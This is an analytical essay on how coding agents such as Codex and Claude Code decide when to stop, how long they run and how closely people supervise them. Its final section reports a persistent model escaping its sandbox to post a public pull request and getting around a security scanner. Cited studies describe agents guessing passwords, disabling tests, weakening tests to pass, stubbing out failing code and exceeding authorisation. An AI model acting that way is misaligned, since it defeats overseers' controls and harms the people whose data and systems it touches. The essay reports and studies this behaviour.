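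In Codex, the model doing the work also decides whether it has finished. This is the same model that used to stop early, though it now has stricter instructions. It can open the files and run the tests again, and OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* requires it to compare the objective with this evidence before it marks the goal complete. Still, according to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, Codex stops when it is "confident" that it has reached the stopping condition.

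Claude Code users can also write a script that runs after every turn and determines whether Claude may stop. For the login tests, a script is probably the most reliable check, because it can run the tests itself and no model has to interpret the result.

None of these judges can detect whether the tests are still the right ones, so an agent could make all three pass by weakening the tests. Anthropic suggests adding constraints to the condition, such as "no other test file is modified", but this would still let the agent change the login test file. The programmer would have to forbid that too, unless she suspects that the tests are wrong.

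Osmani (2026), in *Practical Loop Engineering*, stresses that the small model only checks whether the work meets the user's rules, not how good it is, so he has a separate agent review its quality. His example is an agent that accepts a page's speed after measuring only the desktop version, when its user cares about the phone version.

### A checkable goal and a vague one

OpenAI's *Prompting* recommends goals with a measurable target, such as getting a home page to respond to the user in under one second. Suppose the developer with the slow web page sets this goal, adds that all tests must pass, and tells the agent which tool to measure with. In this invented example, the page starts at 3.2 seconds. In the first turn, the agent compresses the images and gets it down to 2.1 seconds, which many agents would report as a success. Because the page is still above the target, the agent continues,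 and removes some unused code to reach 1.3 seconds. In the third turn it reaches 0.9 seconds but breaks a test. It repairs the test in the fourth turn, checks that the page still takes 0.9 seconds, and the goal ends.

Suppose she types "make it faster". After the first turn, the page takes 2.1 seconds instead of 3.2, so the judge could reasonably find the condition met. The goal would then have added nothing to an ordinary prompt. But the judge could also decide that the page isn't fast enough yet, even at 0.9 seconds or 0.5, and the agent would keep speeding it up until it ran out of money or she stopped it. Whether she gets one turn of work or a hundred depends on how the judge interprets "make it faster", and either way she doesn't learn whether the page is fast enough for her customers.

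In *I Accidentally Made Claude Ask Itself the Same Question 1,966 Times*, Sean K (2026) describes using Anthropic's older plugin to give Claude an even vaguer request, "Create an amazing full stack of branding presence for me". He had left the maximum number of rounds at 0, which meant there was no limit. Claude kept asking him what he wanted. Each question ended Claude's turn, so the plugin sent the same request again. After 1,966 rounds over several hours, Claude had produced no branding.

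A question was a reasonable answer to that request, but the plugin could not distinguish it from stopping too soon. Both newer commands have some protection against this. Claude Code returns control to the user if Claude uses no tools for several turns in a row, and Codex doesn't continue automatically after a continuation turn without a tool call. An agent that makes a small change every round would get past both checks. Vaughan warns that a goal like "Make this codebase better" can lead an agent through unrelated files for hours.

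Osmani guards against this with extra conditions. In one of his examples, the agent must reach two measured speed targets, improve at least one measurement in each turn, give up after two turns in a row without improvement, and stop after ten turns at most. The two-turn rule is a crude way to stop the agent when more work isn't worth doing, and it could end a run just before the agent finds the cause of a persistent delay.

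Some jobs have no good stopping condition. knightli's *Codex /goal vs Claude Code /goal* suggests using a goal if you can write down which command to run, what result to expect and which files the agent must not touch. If all you can write is "make this better", an ordinary conversation is safer.

### Setting the standard for good enough

Anthropic explains in its article on loops that when the user defines success, Claude doesn't have to decide what is "good enough" and end the loop early. In Simon's terms, Claude was satisficing with a lower threshold than its users wanted. With a user-defined goal, Claude still satisfices, but it uses the user's threshold.

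Anthropic's explanation does not cover why Claude's threshold was low. Claude may have learned from impatient users to hand over its work quickly, it may have been rewarded for code that compiles, as Huntley argues, or it may overrate its own work. A stated condition would help in all three cases, so the success of /goal is not evidence that impatience was the cause.

The change also makes the user responsible for stating requirements that could otherwise go unsaid. An agent that decides for itself when a page is good enough can consider things nobody mentioned, such as whether the customer can still see the photographs. If the developer writes only "below one second", deleting the photographs would meet the condition. Claude may well have the sense not to do that, but the small model that checks its work has no rule against it. OpenAI recommends that a goal include constraints, boundaries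 and a condition for giving up.

OpenAI tells Codex not to report that it is blocked until the same obstacle has come up in at least three turns in a row, so that it doesn't give up at the first difficulty. If the test database needs a password, for example, the agent may use the extra turns to build a harmless substitute, or it may use them to look for the password. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that there is a 10% chance in each turn that it takes a password from someone else's files. An agent that returned to its user after one turn would do this 10% of the time, while one that had to try for three turns would do it 27% of the time. An agent on a separate machine may have no such files within reach. Still, the rule deliberately weakens one form of moderation, giving up at an obstacle, and the user has to supply the exceptions.

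In June 2026, the LessWrong author asked Claude Fable 5 to try /goal and note any concerns. Claude wrote that the new version was much better, because the judge looks at evidence instead of demanding a claim of completion. But when Claude explicitly asked to stop, the reply didn't acknowledge the request. Claude recommended adding "or document why it isn't achievable" to any goal that runs unattended. A model's account of its own experience is weak evidence about what goes on inside it, but the advice is sound anyway. According to the current documentation, the judge can declare a goal impossible, though it still has to recognise that the goal is impossible.

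### Budgets, turn limits and time limits

A user who writes a poor condition can still limit the damage by capping the run. The caps differ in what they count:

| Limit | Value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget for a Codex goal | Optional; Vaughan suggests 100,000–500,000 tokens for a small repair and 2–10 million for a large migration | Text the model processes |
| Turn limit for a Claude Code goal | Optional; Anthropic's examples are 5 tries and 20 turns | Returns to work |
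| Expiry of a recurring task in Claude Code | 7 days after the user creates it | Calendar time |
| Daily limit on Routines, as of May 2026 | 5 runs on the Pro plan, up to 25 on Team and Enterprise plans | Runs started |

A token budget is the closest of these to a limit on cost. When a Codex goal reaches its budget, the agent gets a message to wrap up and shouldn't start anything substantial after that. Vaughan calls the budget advisory because the agent can overshoot it before the message arrives, and says there is no hard cap on what one goal can cost.

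A turn limit doesn't determine how long an agent runs. Twenty turns take 40 minutes at two minutes each and ten hours at half an hour each. In Claude Code, the limit is also only a phrase in the condition. Claude reports how many turns it has used, and the small model judges from the conversation whether the limit has passed. The old plugin had a real counter, but as Sean K discovered, it helps only if someone sets it.

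Neither company's guide to /goal gives a maximum running time. Claude Code does have a partial substitute for when a long command, such as a test suite, hangs. After 30 minutes, it prompts Claude to check on the command. If the session is otherwise idle, it prompts Claude again an hour later and then two hours after that. After three checks, the prompts stop until the user sends another message. A command that hangs at 10 p.m. may therefore get its last check at 1:30 a.m. In earlier versions, the checks could continue indefinitely.

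Recurring tasks expire after seven days. Osmani had been telling people it was three before he learned the correct figure. The tasks can also end sooner, because they belong to one session and run on the user's own computer, which has to stay on. For work that should outlast the session, the user needs a Routine in the cloud.

AI Central reported that Anthropic limits daily runs of Routines and sells credits for more. One of Anthropic's own examples, a Routine that looks for bug reports every hour, needs 24 runs a day, which just fits within the largest limit but is almost five times the Pro limit. The cap restricts how often an agent starts, but not how long each run lasts. Since users can pay to exceed it, it probably has more to do with Anthropic's computing costs than with keeping agents from doing too much.

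All these limits apply whether or not a user is waiting, and most are easy to raise or leave unset. An impatient user at the screen will stop a run that has gone on too long, even if they planned no limit. A budget only helps people who set one in advance, and those who write the vaguest goals are probably the least likely to do so.

### Human review as a limit

Someone usually has to read an agent's output before anyone uses it, and agents have greatly increased the amount to read. A study of 802 developers (He et al., 2026) found 2.09 times the baseline number of pull requests. With the same increase, a team that used to open and review ten pull requests a day would open about 21. If its reviewers still managed only ten a day, more than 100 would be waiting after two working weeks.

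Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap further along. AI increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Review may account for part of the difference, but a release also needs decisions about what to build, testing with customers and coordination between teams. Some of the extra activity may also have had little value. We can't tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to review.

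A backlog of unread pull requests doesn't stop an agent, which can open the hundredth as easily as the first. Review restrains agents only if people respond to the backlog by giving them less to do. There is some reason to expect this, since the best background run in the web page example was shorter once the effort of reading the results was counted. Osmani runs at most about five agents at once. But his own open-source project until recently received up to 80 or 90 pull requests a day, and he responded by using agents to summarise new submissions and close those that break its rules. Anthropic also recommends using a second agent to review code, because it hasn't seen the first agent's reasoning. If such reviewers become good enough, the queue will shrink while the agents do just as much work.

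Review can also fail when there is no backlog. Osmani once asked an agent to look at competing products, find gaps in his own and write code to fill them. He read its research but not the code closely, and almost published some of the changes. When he did look, he found that they would have made the product much more complicated for little benefit. He had nearly let the agent decide whether they were worth making. The changes met his request, so a checker that tested only for that would probably have approved them.

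Even careful reviewers see the work only after the run has ended. They can still reject a bad change to the login page before any customer sees it, so review does restrain what agents do to a product. But it can't undo actions the agent took during the run, such as sending a Slack message under its owner's name or opening a file while looking for a password.

Osmani's answer is to choose which jobs to leave unattended. He gladly hands over documentation and test coverage checks. If a task involves authentication, security or finance, he watches the agent closely, even when he has given it a good specification and a stopping condition. By that rule, the programmer with the failing login tests should stay and watch her agent.

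## How long agents run, and how often someone is still waiting

Under Osmani's rule, the programmer should stay and watch her agent, but we need usage records to know how many people do. Several companies that sell or study coding agents have published records of when agents started and stopped, but these don't include whether the person who sent the request was watching.

### Turn lengths in Claude Code

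In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds from the start of work until the user got control back. The median had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the preceding few months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable.

In Anthropic's data, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A programmer who sends 50 requests a day would see a turn that long about once every four working weeks.

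Anthropic thinks this smooth rise may reflect heavy users coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious jobs, along with improvements to the product. It doesn't mention impatience, though a user who has stopped watching may well hand over bigger jobs.

After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users had doubled by mid-February, and Anthropic thinks the new users may have changed the mix of use. It also suspects that people came back from the holidays with tightly defined work tasks instead of hobby projects. That would fit the claim about waiting, since someone with a hobby project can do something else while the agent runs. But mistakes in a hobby project also matter less, which is another reason to leave the agent alone. Latent Space read the same chart as a dip followed by a rebound when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. If that reading is right, new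 models affect the longest turns more than the smooth rise suggests.

Turn length is also only a rough measure of how much work an agent does, because a better model may finish the same job sooner and an agent can start subagents, which are helpers that work in parallel. An agent could therefore do twice as much in a turn of the same length.

Anthropic's figures suggest that users very rarely cut agents off for being slow. Users interrupted between 5% and 9% of turns, depending on how experienced they were, and 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Multiplying the two gives about one turn in a hundred, though this is only approximate because the percentages come from different groups of users.

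Impatience could still limit how long agents run, because interruptions would also be rare if Claude had learned to stop before people got annoyed, or if users had learned to ask only for quick things. But the estimate does count against the simplest version of the claim, in which an agent would work for an hour if its user didn't keep stopping it after a few minutes.

### Approvals and interruptions

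Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

Anthropic attributes the combination to a change in how users oversee the agent. Users who approve each step can refuse a bad one and so have little need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. If so, many experienced users were still watching, or at least checking in occasionally. Anthropic adds that experienced users may also have been doing harder work, which needs more correction.

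When Anthropic collected these figures, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so users had to opt out. That default has since changed, so the share of sessions without manual approval has probably risen, and it is now a weaker measure of users' trust.

Anthropic's own staff also intervened less between August and December 2025. Their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Presumably they intervened less partly because Claude needed fewer corrections.

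Claude also returned to its user sooner on harder tasks. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. So the tasks that might have run longest ended more often with a question from Claude than with an interruption from an impatient user.

Anthropic had Claude rate almost a million tool calls made by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, and a person appeared to be involved in 73% of them. When Anthropic checked by hand, Claude had sometimes detected a person where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported nobody. So 73% is an upper limit, and at least a quarter of the calls involved nobody. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. A person who approves a payment hours later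 can count as involved, so not every call that involved a person had someone waiting.

The study is also limited to one company's models from late 2025 to early 2026. Claude assigned the labels, including the reasons for interruptions, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the conversations to check them. The turn lengths come only from what Anthropic calls interactive sessions, which a person opened but may not have stayed to watch.

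### Later measurements of running time

Jellyfish, a company that analyses how software teams work, repeated part of Anthropic's study with its customers' Claude Code records from the spring of 2026. Its report, *AI Agent Autonomy*, gives a median run time of 1 minute, a 95th percentile of 8 minutes, a 99th of 27 minutes and a 99.9th of 94 minutes. Jellyfish describes these as session lengths in one place and treats them as turn lengths in another. It also counts anything under a minute as one minute, so its median is consistent with Anthropic's 45 seconds.

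The 94 minutes are about twice Anthropic's figure for January, partly because Jellyfish also counts time when the agent is idle. Its researchers looked at a small sample of the longest runs. One agent had taken over three hours because it was waiting for an automatic build and test process to finish. Another restarted every ten minutes to check on something and produced nothing.

These percentiles also imply that the longest 5% of turns took up more time than the shorter half. Out of 1,000 turns, the longest 50 must have lasted at least 657 minutes in total, and the shortest 500 at most 500 minutes. So although agents almost always answer within a few minutes, a good part of their working time goes to turns that few people would sit through.

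Jellyfish also estimated how closely people supervised agents from the share of each turn in which the user was active, counting 30% or less as low supervision. Supervision was low in only 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length, but in 83% of the longest turns. Much of this difference arises because the same amount of activity is a smaller share of a longer turn. Two minutes of typing is two thirds of a three-minute turn but 2% of a 94-minute one. The measure also misses users who watch without typing.

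The longest turns produced about 20 times as many commits (saved changes to the code) and 11 times as many merged pull requests as turns below the 90th percentile. But they also lasted far longer than a typical short turn, so this doesn't prove that an hour of long-running work yields more than an hour of short exchanges.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It counts actions rather than minutes. A typical session had about four turns, and each request set off about ten actions on average, sometimes over a hundred. Users made around 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made around 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

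A request from someone who seemed to be a novice at the task led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to twelve. When Anthropic compared people doing similar work of similar value with similar models, each of the four steps from novice to expert was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% in all. Most of the raw gap may therefore come from differences in the work experts bring. An expert's time is usually worth more than a novice's, so if turns were short mainly because waiting takes up users' valuable time, we might expect experts to get shorter turns.

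Anthropic left non-interactive use out of this study too, and describes it as "a substantial share of activity". This use matters most for the claim that losing the waiting user removes a limit on AI agents, because nobody is waiting.

### OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers heavier users, the company's own research staff. It groups the tasks they gave to coding agents by how long a person would need for them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group needed at least one intervention by a person.

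Those hours are human working time, so an agent may have finished such a task in 40 minutes. OpenAI used a model to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It doesn't say what counted as an intervention or how long the agents had been running when one occurred. A researcher who answers a question the next morning and one who corrects the agent every five minutes would appear in the same half.

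Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days, or about 25 hours, for every day of human work. Three agents running through the working day or one running around the clock would produce roughly that figure. More researchers were running four or more agents at once, counting subagents started by their agents, so much of the growth probably came from running more agents in parallel rather than from longer runs.

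A person running several agents can't be waiting for all of them. Cursor found that 86.6% of its heaviest customers had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of those in the middle band. Anthropic would still count each such session in Claude Code as interactive. People can therefore stop waiting by opening a second window, without using a background product.

The median OpenAI researcher now uses more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outsiders, and one in ten uses more than $7,000. In the example of the slow web page, the developer's time cost $100 an hour and the cost of computing hardly mattered. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's daily computing costs more than six hours of that developer's time. Where people run agents on that scale, money has also become a serious limit.

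### How much work has moved to the cloud

Cloud agents are the least likely to have someone waiting, because their makers built them for people who are doing something else. In February, Truell (2026) wrote in *The third era of AI software development* that cloud agents created 35% of the pull requests Cursor merged into its own code. Two days earlier, Cursor had put the figure at more than 30%. A May conference programme, Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), still listed "30%+" for a talk by Cursor's engineers, so these figures don't show whether the share grew in the spring.

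Cursor sells these agents, and its engineers are likely to use them sooner and more than anyone else. Truell expected the agents to do the vast majority of development work within a year. According to Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, which tracks public code on GitHub, 21% of sampled pull requests carried an agent's mark by the end of October 2026. That figure includes work by agents that people watched as they ran.

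Some people keep returning to a job after they hand it to a cloud agent. In Cursor's data for June 2026, about a third of single-turn cloud conversations opened a pull request, and 67% of those pull requests were merged. Among conversations with 12 or more turns, over four in five opened one, and 59% of those were merged. So about 22% of single-turn conversations ended in merged code, compared with at least 47% of the long ones. People are more likely to continue a conversation that is going well, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the extra turns. Someone who returns a dozen times is still supervising the agent, but at a slower pace than at the screen.

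The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting AI coding stats from Cursor* reports that the share of Cursor's users who let agents save code changes without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in one month, at about the time of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The newsletter takes this to mean that these developers no longer check the code themselves, but some may read it later, in the pull request.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found that 55.7% of 230 merged agent pull requests from larger public projects in May and June 2026 had a human reviewer. The share was 87.5% for Cursor's agents and 38.7% for Codex. The median time to merge was 4.3 hours for Cursor's agents and 11 minutes for Codex. An 11-minute merge could mean that the programmer was waiting to accept the work, or that she had set the project to accept it automatically and left. The samples are small, averaging fewer than 40 pull requests per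 agent.

The December edition from Amplifying (2026) reports that 44% of 268 pieces of merged agent work had a human reviewer. But it introduces the figure with the claim that "most" merged agent work still passes a human, and in the earlier sample 44% was the share that merged without a reviewer. The new figure may therefore be reversed, so it isn't good evidence that review has declined.

### Runs that lasted for days

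Companies have described a few much longer jobs in some detail. Asana, which makes software for organising work, had to move its website's tests from Enzyme, an abandoned testing tool, to a newer one. Asana's *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026) describes how its engineers gave OpenAI's Codex a five-sentence goal and let it run day and night. OpenAI's *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026) is an advertisement about the same project.

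The second job was to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reports that Bun's developer, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of the model. The only figures for the longest single runs come from Noqta's *Cursor Launches Cloud Agents That Code Autonomously for Days*, which is credited to an "AI Bot" and deserves little trust.

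| Job | Duration | Agents at once | How often a person checked | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving Asana's tests | 2 calendar weeks, with about a week and a half of engineering time | Up to 4 | Every morning and evening | Asana, and OpenAI as the seller |
| Translating Bun | 11 days | About 64 | For most of the 11 days | Bun's developer |
| Waiting for a build and test process | Over 3 hours | 1 | Not stated | Jellyfish Research, from customers' records |
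| Cursor's long-running agents | 25 to over 52 hours | Not stated | Not stated | Noqta, an automated summary |

The first two durations are for whole projects, and no single turn lasted 11 days. Neither project was really unattended. Asana's engineers stepped in most often because their own tools were slow and unreliable, not because they were impatient. One code check, for example, sometimes took more than ten minutes. Truell mentions the same problem at Cursor, where one flaky test that a person would work around can interrupt every agent.

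Sumner was much busier. Before the translation began, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to convert the code, then tried the process on three files. Two minutes into the first full run, the agents began to undo one another's unfinished work, and he had to forbid the commands that caused it. Later he asked for code that would compile, and Claude replaced the functions that didn't compile with empty ones. According to Bun's account, he read the agents' output for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong.

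Between 2 and 3 in the morning on 6 May, the agents saved 306 changes. They had slowed to 16 an hour by 5 and saved none from 6 to 8. Between 9 and 11 they saved over 1,100, including the busiest hour of the project. Sumner blames the uneven pace on a slow disk, which could freeze everything for minutes. But the two-hour gap would also fit agents that had finished their work overnight and stood idle until he came back. If so, his sleep, rather than his patience, limited how long they ran.

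The web page example used an invented price of $6 an hour for computing, which is lower than reported spending suggests. Asana spent about $11,000 on model use, or about $8 an hour for each of its four agents if they all ran without a break for two weeks. Bun's $165,000 for 64 agents over 11 days comes to about $10 an hour on the same assumption. The agents surely ran less than that, so the true hourly prices were higher. At $10 an hour, the best background run in the example lasts about an hour instead of 99 minutes. A waiting developer at $100 an hour would still cost ten times as much as the agent, so the example's main point holds up fairly well.

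### Paying for speed

Companies still sell faster agents, which suggests that people still wait for them. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's $500 plan includes a faster Astra. Cursor's pricing page lists both "Cloud agents & automations" and "Faster Chat responses" under its $30-a-month plan, so the same customer apparently wants both at different times of day. According to Plushcap, an index of company blogs, Cursor also advertised in June 2026 that its code reviewer had become over three times as fast and 22% cheaper.

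Suppose a turn takes ten minutes, half of it spent generating text and half running tests. A fast mode like Anthropic's, at 2.5 times the usual speed, cuts text generation to two minutes but doesn't speed up the tests, so the turn takes seven minutes. A developer who waits for it saves three minutes, or $5 of her time. If she has gone home, she saves nothing. Most of the demand for speed should therefore come from people who are waiting, and some from people with a deadline, such as an engineer whose website is down.

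The extra speed doesn't restore the old rhythm of typing and answering. Even if Claude spent all of its median 45-second turn generating text, a fast mode would shorten the turn only to 18 seconds, and Nielsen expects people's thoughts to wander after 10. A developer who pays for the fast mode gets her answer sooner, but she has probably looked at something else while waiting.

None of this measures how many people pay for speed. The evidence that users want speed is clearer in everyday chat, where OpenAI has shortened thinking times because users preferred it.

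### The kind of work people leave running

Asana and Bun both had a large set of tests that the agents could use to tell whether each piece of the job was right. Bun's tests contained a million separate checks and didn't depend on the language the program was written in. A goal loop works well on such a job, and a person can look in twice a day without losing much.

They were also jobs that people might not have done otherwise. Asana had been working on its migration since 2022 and expected to need another five years at that pace. Orosz (2026), in *We need to talk about migrations with AI*, is sure that without AI the company would have kept putting it off. Nobody was going to sit and wait for this work, so moving it to agents adds long runs without lengthening any turn that someone used to watch. That may be one reason the median turn in Claude Code hardly changed while the longest turns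 nearly doubled in length.

Long turns aren't confined to such chores. Jellyfish Research found almost the same mix of work in pull requests from long turns as from short ones. New features made up 22% to 25% in every group, and repairs 25% to 27%. Long turns contained slightly more feature work and slightly less tidying of old code. Length seems to depend less on the type of task than on its size, how long the tests take, and how much the user is willing to hand over at once.

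Running time is also becoming harder to define. Moore (2026), in *Weekly AI Dev News Digest*, reports that since August, Cursor's cloud agents have been able to subscribe to a pull request or a Slack conversation and resume when something happens there. An agent might follow a pull request for three days but work for only ten minutes in total, fixing a failed test on Monday and answering a comment on Wednesday. A company could count that as one three-day run or two short turns, and published figures could double or halve because of that choice alone.

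If the steady median is a fair guide, the pressure to answer quickly has barely eased for most requests to a coding agent. It has eased a great deal for a small share of requests that account for much of the running time. The programmer with three failing login tests probably still gets her answer in a few minutes, and she may well still be there to read it. A company could test whether her presence makes the answer shorter by comparing turns in which the agent's window was in front with turns in which it was hidden, but no company has published that comparison.

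## What models trained to persist do differently

An agent that runs overnight can still give up at the first obstacle unless its maker trains it to keep going. OpenAI trained an internal model to work alone for very long periods, and announced in May 2026 that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what else the model did during limited, monitored use inside the company.

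Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction. The new model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain an agent's work. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't caught this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

### A result posted in public

One case came from an internal evaluation on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask for a pull request on GitHub. The sandbox should have prevented this, but after an hour the model got around the restriction and opened a public pull request.

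OpenAI soon closed the request, but other contestants had already seen it. The next six records all cite it and together lowered the record from 3,030 steps to 2,890. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 set one of them. The harm was small, since the contest exists to share such results. If the model had posted customers' data, closing the request would not have helped much.

OpenAI reports that earlier models were less persistent, found no way out and gave up on the pull request. This suggests that some of them had also tried to follow the contest's instructions. If so, the new model may have had much the same aim but tried for longer or was more capable.

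In another case, while working on a problem, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to retrieve them. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model got around it and wrote openly in its comments to the user that it was doing so. A programmer reading along could have stopped it there, whether or not she was in a hurry. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone read the comments in time.

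### Training and running time changed together

OpenAI had trained the new model to persist, and it could work for much longer than the earlier models and was probably more capable. OpenAI also doesn't say how long it let the earlier models try. We therefore can't tell from the comparison whether a waiting user had restrained the earlier models.

The speedrun case counts against the simplest form of the claim. Evaluations normally run without anyone waiting for an answer, so the earlier models probably gave up even though nobody was hurrying them. But they might have learned to give up from training meant for impatient users.

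But the model also needed time. A user who lost patience after ten minutes would have ended the hour-long attempt before it succeeded, however persistent the model was. In Anthropic's records from early 2026, fewer than one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted an hour or more. A longer run also gives any agent more time to find a harmful way past an obstacle, as the earlier calculation of risk over time showed.

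The main explanations for moderate agents make different predictions about what happens if the deadline moves from ten minutes to the next morning and nothing else changes:

| Explanation | What a later deadline should do | What else should change the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | The agent works longer and tries more ways past an obstacle | Little else |
| Trained habit | Very little | Training the model to persist, even if a user is waiting |
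| Ability | The work improves if time was short, but the agent fails at the same hard steps | A more capable model |
| Permissions | Very little | Wider or vaguer permission, or an approved way to hand the job back |
| Cost | Very little until the money runs out | A larger budget or cheaper computing |

### Evidence for habit, permissions and cost

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents that had days to work on research projects and could check their remaining time and money at any moment. Both finished after spending less than half of their budget for model use. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected its paper again. On another test, PostTrainBench, a person had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

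That looks more like a trained habit than a response to impatience in the moment, because these agents had information that time remained. But the habit doesn't have to come from impatient users. The paper attributes it to training on human data, which leaves models with inaccurate estimates of what an agent can do in a few hours.

Stating permissions in the prompt has a large effect on what agents do, even when the request is harmless. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) measured how often agents did things nobody had authorised, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it could touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs on the same tasks without that statement. An operator who moves an agent to the background and also gives it a vaguer prompt could therefore see it do more, and wrongly attribute this to the missing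 user.

An agent may also persist because it has no acceptable way to stop. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models software to repair and then broke something in the environment, for example by making the source files read-only. Some faults went away if the agent tried again, but others needed outside help. Each agent had 80 steps. When a fault needed outside help, the agent found enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, typically within about eight steps, but in about a third of all these runs it still used all 80. Some agents guessed passwords, read protected ones or disabled the tests. Every such attempt that the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

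Chen and colleagues blame training that rewards agents for completing tasks. They didn't retrain a model to check this, but they gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person. This cut the share of runs that used up the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe attempt after the evidence was available from 3.89% to 0.68%. Nobody was waiting in either condition, so a clear way to stop restrained the agents even without an impatient user. The tool had little effect on one small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it. It also led to a few handovers on faults that another try would have cleared.

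Codex requires an agent to hit the same obstacle in three turns before it reports itself blocked, which is a reasonable guard against those early handovers. But the rule would work poorly for a read-only file, because more attempts can only waste time or do harm.

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) ran small open models on short bug repairs, with and without a token limit. In the main comparison, the limit cut average use from 10,088 tokens per run to 630, and the share of bugs repaired from 73.5% to 53.5%. Without the limit, a quarter of the runs continued until they hit a much higher safety limit of 40,000 tokens. Stating a budget without enforcing it did little to reduce average use, which fell only to 9,281 tokens.

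### An experiment that varies only the deadline

None of these studies varied how soon a person wanted the result. An experimenter could do that by running one model many times on the three failing login tests, with the same files, permissions and token budget each time. In half of the runs, the experimenter would add a sentence to the prompt telling the agent that the programmer is at her screen and needs the repair within ten minutes. In the other half, the experimenter would add a sentence of similar length telling it that she will look tomorrow morning.

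The length of the added sentence matters. Nabi and colleagues found that an irrelevant sentence, saying only that the task was one of a batch, raised the agent's repair rate under the token limit from 53.5% to 60.7%. Telling the agent the limit raised the rate to only 57.9%. The budget notice would have looked useful if it had been compared only with a prompt that had no extra sentence. Wording matters too. The negotiating agents that Sehgal and colleagues tested responded better to an urgent phrase than to a countdown.

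The program should not cut off the ten-minute runs, because that would hide what the agent chose to do. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 accept or reject simulated laboratory samples, with a preset rejection if the answer came too late. With a limit of 2.1 seconds, the late answers were worth about five times as much as the on-time ones. The model tended to reason longest where reasoning helped most, so the deadline discarded its most valuable answers. An agent cut off like this could look less able or more modest than it is.

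The experimenter would record how long each run lasted, which files the agent changed and how often it asked a question. To see what the agent does at an obstacle, she could make one test depend on a password it doesn't have, leave a fake password in a colleague's folder, and count it as overreach if the agent takes the fake one.

If an agent took it in 1% of the urgent runs and 3% of the relaxed ones, she would need roughly 800 runs of each kind to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. At half an hour per run and $10 an hour, the runs would cost about $8,000.

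A company like OpenAI could repeat the experiment with a version of the same model that it had trained to persist. The ordinary model might take the password in 1% of runs whatever the deadline, and the persistent one in 2% of urgent runs and 15% of relaxed ones. These figures are invented, but such a result is possible, and it would mean that training a model to persist increases password-taking mainly when the model has more time. Restoring the urgent deadline or undoing the training would then remove most of the harm.

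The closest existing test is *GPUPhysBench* (2026), in which an Opus model and a GPT model wrote physics simulations for graphics processors at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the usual deadline. As the deadline lengthened, the share of Opus's programs that ran at least half as fast as a reference solution rose from 54% to 66% to 76%, while GPT's share went from 36% to 42% to 40%. At the usual deadline, both models typically finished in half the time or less and never ran out. A later deadline therefore changed how hard Opus worked, much as the latency explanation predicts, but made little difference to GPT. Each model made only one attempt at each deadline.

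Other comparisons mostly show what happens when time is too short for the job. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asked agents to write tasks that would be suitably difficult for another model. When Kimi K3 had 180 minutes instead of 45, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, largely because it could try its drafts on the other model and adjust them. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) had coding agents write software tests. When the time limit rose from 60 seconds to 600, the average share of Java tests that ran successfully rose from 10.5% to 92.4%. An agent with 60 seconds has no time to run its work and repair it, so it isn't choosing to do less.

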